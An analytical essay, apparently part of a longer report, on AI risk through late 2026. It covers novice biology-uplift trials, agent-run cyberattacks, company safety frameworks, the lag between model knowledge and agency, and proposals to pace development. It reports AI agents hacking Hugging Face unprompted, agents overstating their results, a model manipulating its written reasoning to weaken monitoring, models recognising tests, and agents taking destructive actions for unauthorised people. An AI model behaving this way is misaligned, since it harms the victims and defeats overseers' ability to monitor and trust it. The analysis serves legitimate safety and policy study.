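*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in summer 2025. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked alone on five tasks modelled on the stages of making a virus. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. Half had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual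 safety filters. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse at the tasks. A group of specialists and successful forecasters had predicted that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without it.

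The models seem to have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 smaller steps across four of the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

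Combining the results of all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

A result near the top of that range would still matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The summer 2025 trial's results make a fivefold uplift unlikely for the models it tested, but they can't rule one out for later models.

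### How high scores and small gains can both be true

One reason is that the internet already supplies much of the knowledge. Suppose, hypothetically, that novices can find the right information 60% of the time online and 90% of the time with a model, and that 10% of those who find it succeed in the laboratory. The model then raises the success rate from 6% to 9%. In groups the size of Active Site's, that means about seven successes instead of five, a difference that chance could easily hide. In the actual trial, even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

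Another possible limit is tacit knowledge, or skill that is hard to put into words, such as seeing at a glance that cells are unhealthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn things from watching a procedure that they can't learn from a written answer.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) objects that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. According to the paper, people can learn basic techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but need years of experience to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. The trial partly supports this view. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But few people completed the whole sequence,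 so a long project can be hard even when its individual skills are easy to learn.

More of the failures came from bad advice than the original analysis suggested. SecureBio and RAND researchers reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task, which began with a choice people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle.

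But in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that many of the 56 asked for several options, including the right one, and then used the wrong one. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so this rate probably overstates what the others would have achieved with better advice.

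Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If so, repeating the trial with newer models could find a larger gain. In the original trial, the models' stored knowledge was apparently worse than their scores suggested, at least when a novice asked the questions.

A novice also has trouble catching a model's mistakes. Virology tests use precise questions written by experts, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or which answer to distrust. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. In the dishwasher example, the person sees a wet floor and knows the advice was wrong. In a laboratory, the effects of a bad choice may not appear for days, and the person may not be able to tell which step caused them.

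The results are quite different when the whole task happens on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. Yet the models often did better alone than with a novice's help.

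Tidy test questions may still exaggerate how useful models are in practice. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, points out that real laboratory work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. Agents also find it hard to choose what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents records of 20 real research decisions and asked for the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. A one-sentence hint often showed that an agent had the necessary knowledge. An experienced scientist could supply such a hint, but a novice usually couldn't.

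This is a reason to worry about people with training, whom the largest laboratory trial left out. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. The cases don't show that any of the scientists intended harm. But a scientist already has the practical skill that novices lacked, and can more easily recognise bad advice. METR points out that trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

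### How the human share shrank in computer crime

Computer crime resembles software engineering, where agency improved first, because it needs no laboratory skill and attackers often learn within seconds whether something has worked. In early 2024, OpenAI reported closing the accounts of five government-linked groups that had used its models for tasks such as translating documents, looking up public information and fixing errors in code. People did nearly everything else, and OpenAI judged that the models gave them only limited help.

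By August 2025, a criminal could delegate much more to an AI agent. Anthropic reported that one person had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Claude Code carried out much of the operation and helped decide how much money to demand.

That November, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

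If those percentages measured human effort accurately, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations as before. The true gain was probably smaller, because the remaining decisions may have been the hardest part. The agent's reports also overstated its results, sometimes listing login details that didn't work or describing public information as secret, so people had to check them. People were still supplying the goal and some of the error recovery. Anthropic published few technical details, and some outside security researchers complained that they couldn't verify its account.

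The Hugging Face break-in, disclosed in July 2026, required even less human direction, because nobody had told the agents to attack the company. It shows that agents can now break into a real company's systems without a person choosing each target. It provides little evidence about how well an agent could run a criminal operation for months, since the agents were trying to pass a test.

Agents have taken over some kinds of misuse more than others. That same month, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a campaign to influence public opinion by itself. Even a version trained to help without the usual refusals was well below the level needed. Someone running such a campaign with that model would still have to supply much of the agency.

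## How the order of arrival changed which dangers received attention

Before 2022, the best-known writers on AI risk worried mostly about a capable agent taking power from people. The safety rules that AI companies began publishing in 2023 gave at least as much weight to the danger that people might use a model to make a weapon or break into computers. By late 2026 the companies were again worrying about agents, and about AI that speeds up AI research. These shifts roughly follow the order in which the abilities arrived, although the first rules already covered autonomous AI, and the companies downgraded much of that material just as agents were improving.

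### What each danger requires

A threat model is an account of who or what causes harm, by what steps and with which capabilities. The three main ones need different mixtures of knowledge and agency:

| Threat model | Knowledge needed | Agency needed | Source of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | More than the person could easily find elsewhere | Little, if the person does the work | A person |
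| Loss of control | Enough to get past people's defences | A great deal | The AI system, or a task it takes too far |
| AI research that speeds itself up | Expert knowledge of machine learning | Some at first, much more as people step back | The company |

People can misuse a model that has broad knowledge even if it can't yet act reliably over long periods, although the uplift trials found that novices gained much less in the laboratory than on written tasks. Loss of control requires an agent that can keep going while people try to stop it, so Carlsmith's argument didn't apply to the chatbots of 2023.

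The danger from AI speeding up AI research falls between those that require only broad knowledge and those that require reliable long-horizon agency. A chatbot that explains an error message already saves a researcher some time, but progress accelerates itself only when AI does enough of the work for the next model to arrive noticeably sooner. This can be dangerous even if the AI has no bad goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that faster AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly.

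The same order, knowledge before agency, appears within misuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each danger, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High by giving real help to novices who want to create a known threat, which takes mostly knowledge. It can reach Critical by carrying out the whole process with tools and no human intervention, which takes agency.

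Hacking is part of more than one threat model. OpenAI noted that a model good at both hacking and long unsupervised work might evade the controls the company relies on to manage every other risk.

### What the companies put on their lists

Concern about misuse is older than the chatbots. Miles Brundage and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in 2018. GPT-2 posed no serious risk of taking over, but OpenAI held back its largest version for nine months in 2019, partly because people might use it to mass-produce fake news.

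In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from a research centre on AI governance, counts 11 other companies that followed and describes such frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The main thresholds of three companies changed as follows:

| Company | First framework | Later framework |
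|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: catastrophic misuse; early ability to survive and copy itself without help | July 2026: help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with new ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| OpenAI | December 2023: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; persuasion; autonomy | April 2025: chemical and biological weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement |
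| Google DeepMind | May 2024: biological weapons; hacking; autonomy; AI research | September 2025: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; AI research; reasoning that could undermine human control |

All three companies listed autonomy in their first frameworks, when the best agents could barely complete tasks that take a person a few minutes. Google DeepMind's framework described a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented computers.

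All three companies then reduced the role of autonomy in their safety frameworks. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that if a model could survive and copy itself at the level the company had first considered, this would prompt more testing and faster preparation but would not automatically require stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind dropped its separate autonomy category in February 2025 and added one for deceptive AI. In April 2025, OpenAI split its autonomy category, kept self-improvement among the dangers it tracks most closely, and moved the rest to a list for further research. Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risks.

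One of the items OpenAI moved was "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. This is close to long-horizon agency, and OpenAI moved it in the year when horizons grew from under an hour to about five hours. The item still had some effect, because OpenAI's suggested response to it was to require a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that was highly capable in a tracked area.

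### How automated research became a threshold

Anthropic added its first threshold for AI research in the same October 2024 revision that demoted autonomy. The current version of the threshold, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as in force in December, is met if either the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or the pace of AI progress has doubled, or is about to, for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

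Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, the amount of computing triples in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, so effective computing grows 9-fold. At double the pace, it grows 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a year, not 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity is different, because twice as much research doesn't necessarily bring twice as much progress.

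Anthropic's models came close to this line in summer 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed it, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, which would mean growth of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold in the example above. However, most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the line by July.

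On 10 November, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the filing, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The public can't check those expectations, because Anthropic had kept its forecasts for future models out of METR's published assessment. But there is a good reason to use forecasts, because the research behind a new model is already finished by the time its scores show faster progress.

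OpenAI set a much higher bar for its Critical level of self-improvement. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it can produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time each took in 2024. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development at that level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also sets out stricter measures for the whole industry, but won't promise to follow them if other companies don't.

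### From release to training

A chatbot can help an outsider make a weapon only after the outsider gets access to it, so a company worried about misuse can concentrate on its release. An agent can do harm during a test, before the company releases it, as happened in the Hugging Face breach. The journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model responsible because OpenAI had underestimated it.

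OpenAI responded by changing how it trains models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and a longer delay to the company's largest planned run. OpenAI also promised to revise its framework to cover training as well as release. In September it gave Astra its first Critical rating for hacking. According to *Path to Astra*, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The rating describes what Astra can do with the right tools and access, and doesn't imply that it would do this without being asked.

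Other documents from 2026 also devote more space to loss of control. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, begins with misaligned AI and spends more than 60 pages on it. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still covers misuse, discussing biological weapons and cyberattacks alongside loss of control.

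The International AI Safety Reports changed less. Governments commissioned them, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs the group of experts who write them. The first full report, from January 2025, said experts broadly agreed that AI could not yet escape human control but disagreed deeply about the next several years. The second, from February 2026, judged that AI still lacked the necessary abilities but warned that it was improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It also noted that models had become more likely to recognise when someone was testing them. Both reports came out before the Hugging Face break-in.

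### Proposals that use the order

If a model can have knowledge without much agency, people might choose how to add agency, or whether to add it. A 2023 proposal distinguished three ways a language model can become an agent. It can imitate an agent from its training text, developers can train it to succeed at tasks, or a scaffold can give it an explicit goal and a series of steps. The proposal favoured scaffolds, much as Christiano did, because people could read the agent's reasoning and change its goals. Developers would still train models to give honest and helpful answers, but wouldn't select whole agents based on their results in the world.

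The proposal also warned that mixing the methods could spoil this advantage, because an agent that acquired its aims through training might misreport its reasoning. Companies have since mixed the methods, so readable reasoning is weaker evidence of an agent's aims than the proposal suggested it could be.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" without agency, which would explain the world but not pursue goals in it. One part would produce theories that might account for the evidence, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories and give a probability for each answer.

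Such a system could also check the actions of ordinary agents. Suppose an agent tries to delete a directory. The Scientist AI assigns a 90% probability to the theory that the files are copies and 10% to the theory that they are the only record of an experiment. If the deletion would be harmful only in the second case, the chance of harm is 10%, and software set to block any action with a chance above 1% would stop the deletion.

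The early language models are some evidence that broad knowledge doesn't require much agency, but weaker evidence that the two will stay separate. Someone could put a Scientist AI in a loop, ask it at each step which action would best achieve a goal, and carry out the answer. People did this with GPT-4 in 2023 and got a poor agent, but a model that gave much better answers might make a much better agent. The design alone also does little to prevent misuse, since a person can supply the agency the model lacks. A company that adopted it would still need to control which users could ask which questions.

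Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, asks more generally which big change will come first. It sketches three paths:

- AI changes little until a breakthrough sets off a rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI.
- Agents that can do ever larger tasks transform the economy, and people learn to manage them by trial and error before that improvement begins.
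- AI first improves how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, which leaves them better prepared for everything else.

Each path requires different preparation. On the first, preparing to automate safety research would matter most. On the third, plans that need ambitious international coordination would become more realistic. Forethought considers the first path unusually dangerous and suggests speeding up other uses of AI to make it less likely. It also suggests that people today may have more influence over early changes than later ones, because they can predict the early ones better and nobody can go back to them afterwards. But some later changes need preparation well in advance, so Forethought doesn't conclude that everyone should work on the earliest ones.

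Knowledgeable chatbots with little agency seemed to make the third path possible. Events in 2026 look more like a mixture of the first two, with agents doing a large share of software work while AI research accelerates. This order is partly the companies' choice. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, though with people remaining part of the process.

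### Other reasons for the shift

The documents also changed because different people were writing them. Philosophers and independent researchers wrote most of the early warnings about takeover, and they could discuss systems that nobody knew how to build. The companies writing later documents have to decide whether to release a particular model next month.

Attention also depended on how easily a danger could be tested. A company can check a model's knowledge of virology in an afternoon with a set of questions, whereas finding out whether an agent would resist control takes long tasks, realistic surroundings and an agent that doesn't recognise the test. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it can measure the relevant ability, and it justified moving long-range autonomy partly by saying that the threat model was not mature enough. Agents were improving quickly when OpenAI made this change,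 which is the best evidence against explaining everything by the order of arrival.

Misuse is probably also easier to explain to governments, which already have laws against hacking and treaties against biological weapons. A company can often deal with misuse without slowing down, because a filter on a released model needn't delay the next one, whereas OpenAI had to stop training runs to make its agents safer. Anthropic's early filters for weapons questions did add about 24% to the cost of running a model, but OpenAI estimates a similar overhead, roughly 20%, for monitoring its agents.

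Commercial convenience can't be the whole explanation, because the international reports also treated loss of control as the more distant danger, and the experts who wrote them weren't selling models. But those experts were writing for governments, so officials' interests may have mattered.

These causes are hard to separate because they depend on one another. Misuse was easier to test partly because models gained knowledge first, and written tests measure knowledge. The Hugging Face break-in showed that agents had become more capable, but it also gave companies a concrete case to show governments.

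The dates when models reached the thresholds are better evidence of the order of arrival than the lists are. Anthropic added safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, OpenAI rated a model Critical for hacking in September 2026, and Anthropic declared its research threshold met that November. The companies chose the thresholds, and models would have reached lower ones for hacking or research sooner. But the companies had written all three into their rules by the end of 2024, before they could know the order in which their models would reach them.

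## Whether the lag gave safety work useful time

For about three and a half years, the best models knew a great deal but couldn't finish long jobs alone. Safety researchers used that time best when they tested dangerous abilities, because a mistake in a test could do little harm. But revenue from chatbots also paid for agents, and some safety methods that worked on chatbots have worked less well on long jobs. By autumn 2026, people inside the leading companies were trying to gain more time for safety work.

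### How long the lag lasted

Going from a one-hour horizon to a 40-hour one takes log₂(40), or about 5.3, doublings. That is 37 months at the long-run pace of seven months per doubling, and 19 months at the recent pace of 3.6 months. Actual progress kept to the faster pace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was just under an hour, came out in February 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, whose horizon is about a working week, followed some 18 months later. Astra's release began a few days before the announcements in early September, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

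The lag lasted about 42 months, counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023. Horizons took 23 months to rise from four minutes to 50 minutes, then only 18 more to reach a week. Researchers therefore had about two years to study knowledgeable models that could do little on their own.

Errors in METR's human times hardly affect this estimate. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, but that would move both ends of the interval. The estimate depends far more on which standard marks the end of the lag. By the standard Naam prefers, success on real work inside the companies, the lag isn't over.

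### What people did with the time

Training on people's ratings, which taught chatbots to follow instructions, didn't need a knowledgeable model. In 2017, Christiano and his colleagues used it to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. But a model had to understand language to follow written instructions. Weak agency also helped, because a rater can read a chatbot's reply in a minute, while a week of an agent's work takes longer to judge.

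Research on models' internal workings also depended more on the models' broad knowledge than on their weakness as agents. In May 2024, Anthropic's researchers identified millions of patterns of activity inside Claude 3 Sonnet, many of which matched recognisable concepts. When they strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in its answers. They could have done the same with a model that was a good agent, and such a model might have run some of the experiments.

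Of all safety work, tests of dangerous abilities depended most on agents being weak. ARC Evals took little risk in 2023 when it let a GPT-4 agent try to steal a password. By 2026, such tests had become dangerous themselves, as Hugging Face discovered.

Outside evaluators got to practise while the stakes were low. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how the group examined GPT-5 before its release. An AI review of the model's written reasoning revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that GPT-5 probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions to make METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. METR staff later helped write a standard on the independence and access of outside evaluators (METR, November 2025).

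However, evaluators don't need agents to be weak, and strong agents may have helped them get more access. In autumn 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began giving embedded evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. The timing doesn't prove that the break-in caused the change.

Models' broad knowledge alone was enough to make the public aware of AI progress, since anyone could try ChatGPT and see within a minute that something had changed. But ChatGPT may also have left people thinking of AI as something that answers questions, which prepared them poorly for agents.

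Lawmakers mostly needed time, so a general slowdown in AI would have helped them as much as weak agents did. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, but legislators did much of the work on its rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow to act.

### What the time cost

AI companies had annual revenue in the tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2025, much of it from chatbots. The game-playing agents of the 2010s attracted a lot of publicity but few paying customers. Without a product that sold, companies would probably have had less to spend on the reinforcement learning that later produced good agents. The companies also kept improving the underlying models, adding to the stock of knowledge that Ladish warns about in the overhang argument.

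Complacency is harder to measure, but OpenAI provided a possible example. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the company spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board. OpenAI noticed only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It had less reason to watch for this after years of working with models that could do little alone, though ordinary haste could also explain the oversight.

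Amodei makes the best case that the lag gave safety work useful time. He argues that the risks of AI depend on "the choices made by the people who build it", and that a careful company can change what its competitors do. When recruits join his company because of a safety practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a period when models were profitable but fairly harmless was a good time to establish such practices.

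Amodei concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, builds on that concession to object that Anthropic pulls its rivals towards superintelligence as well as better safety. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate". He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a company can set an example from second place.

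The two disagree mainly about how hard the remaining problem is. A few years of practice were valuable, even if they came with a faster race, if careful work with known methods can make AI safe, but they were worth less if safety takes ideas that nobody has yet. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave some support to the second view in September 2026. Kahn quotes him as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His statement is more credible because OpenAI profits from moving fast.

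Even useful research from those years may be less valuable than research done later. Christiano guesses that such research becomes twice as valuable once AI is very powerful. If so, the 42 months were worth about 21 months of later work.

### Whether methods from chatbots work on agents

If Anthropic's suspicion about Claudius is right, the training that made the model a pleasant chatbot also made it too willing to give discounts when it ran a shop. OpenAI found that its earlier tests had missed failures that appeared only in long runs. Companies have mostly taught and tested good behaviour in conversations between one model and one user, so that behaviour has to carry over to long tasks, and then to work involving many agents.

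*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents, so its results are only indirect evidence about the move from chatbots to agents.

In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how many deaths to accept to save money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. That would cost 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient.

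A team of nine Claude Mythos Preview agents, one manager and eight programmers, wrote programs that caught a much smaller share of the cases than a single Mythos Preview agent's programs did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but five or less for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. On a second task, in which agents built a news recommender and had to trade page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't tell from one task how a team will behave on another.

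Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Programmers finished their own modules, but teams were less likely than single agents to run the whole program on patient data. Across all the models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams. The difference fell to four points once the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained less of the gap on the news task.

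Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy combined a safety document written by the manager with a safety lead who could change any file. On the sepsis task, teams with both did about as well as single agents, which is fairly encouraging. Agents in teams still seem to show concern for patients, but one of them had to be given the job of acting on it. The study covers only Anthropic's models. Also, a programming agent that sticks to its assigned module is following instructions, which developers usually want.

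Agents have also caused trouble outside teams. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Shapira and others spent several weeks trying to provoke autonomous agents into misbehaving. The agents obeyed people who had no authority over them and took destructive actions.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning, one of the most useful methods from the period, may also be becoming less effective. METR relied partly on GPT-5's written reasoning to judge its behaviour, but Pachocki wrote that developers can rely on such monitoring less and less. According to Kahn, GPT-6 Astra can manipulate its written reasoning, and some models can complete complex tasks without writing out any reasoning. Pachocki expects progress to be limited more and more by how much confidence developers have in monitoring.

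### Buying time on purpose

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which argued that society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI's response accepted that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

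By November, Amodei was proposing laws that would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how quickly companies could use AI to improve AI, and government power to block training or releases that pose an unacceptable risk. Under the proposed limit, a company that developed a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one.

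Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research.

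Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what these measures would achieve:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for fully automated AI research; about 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
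| 60–90-day wait for every improved model, from January 2027 | About 2 months for fully automated AI research; 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

The six-week delay gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep improving their methods, so the postponed run will presumably start with better ones. A waiting period gains more because it applies repeatedly, and each delayed model also starts helping to build its successor later. These figures are medians from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low.

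That figure also measures only the delay to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic wanted the six weeks for security and alignment work, and it still gets six more weeks for that before it begins training this model. One reader of the announcement added that the company was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may matter more than the delay.

### Objections to pacing

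Amodei opposes a full pause. He considers it infeasible, doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and believes that companies can build it safely. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, but he also sees the need for defence as a strong reason to keep training smarter models quickly. Kahn calls this circular because it answers powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument need not be circular, since a model that finds software flaws can help people fix them before a stronger attacker arrives, but it does assume that the defenders can trust their own model.

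Naam's figures support a different objection. If agents are much less capable at real work than the benchmarks suggest, dangerous automation is further away and a slowdown now would do more harm than good.

Lifland thinks Amodei's measures are far too weak. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he would stop AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that his group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Amodei would block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, whereas Lifland would limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research. Lifland's approach depends less on safety tests, which he doesn't think can settle disputed cases yet.

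Competition with China limits how much time American companies can gain by slowing down alone. Amodei says their models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Giving up that whole lead would gain them a year at most, less than a third of the 42 months that the lag provided by accident. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute therefore propose that the United States and China lead an agreement to restrict large training runs and dangerous research. It would include inspections, because neither side trusts the other. Lifland also wants a deal. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume development as slowly as they could without losing the race.
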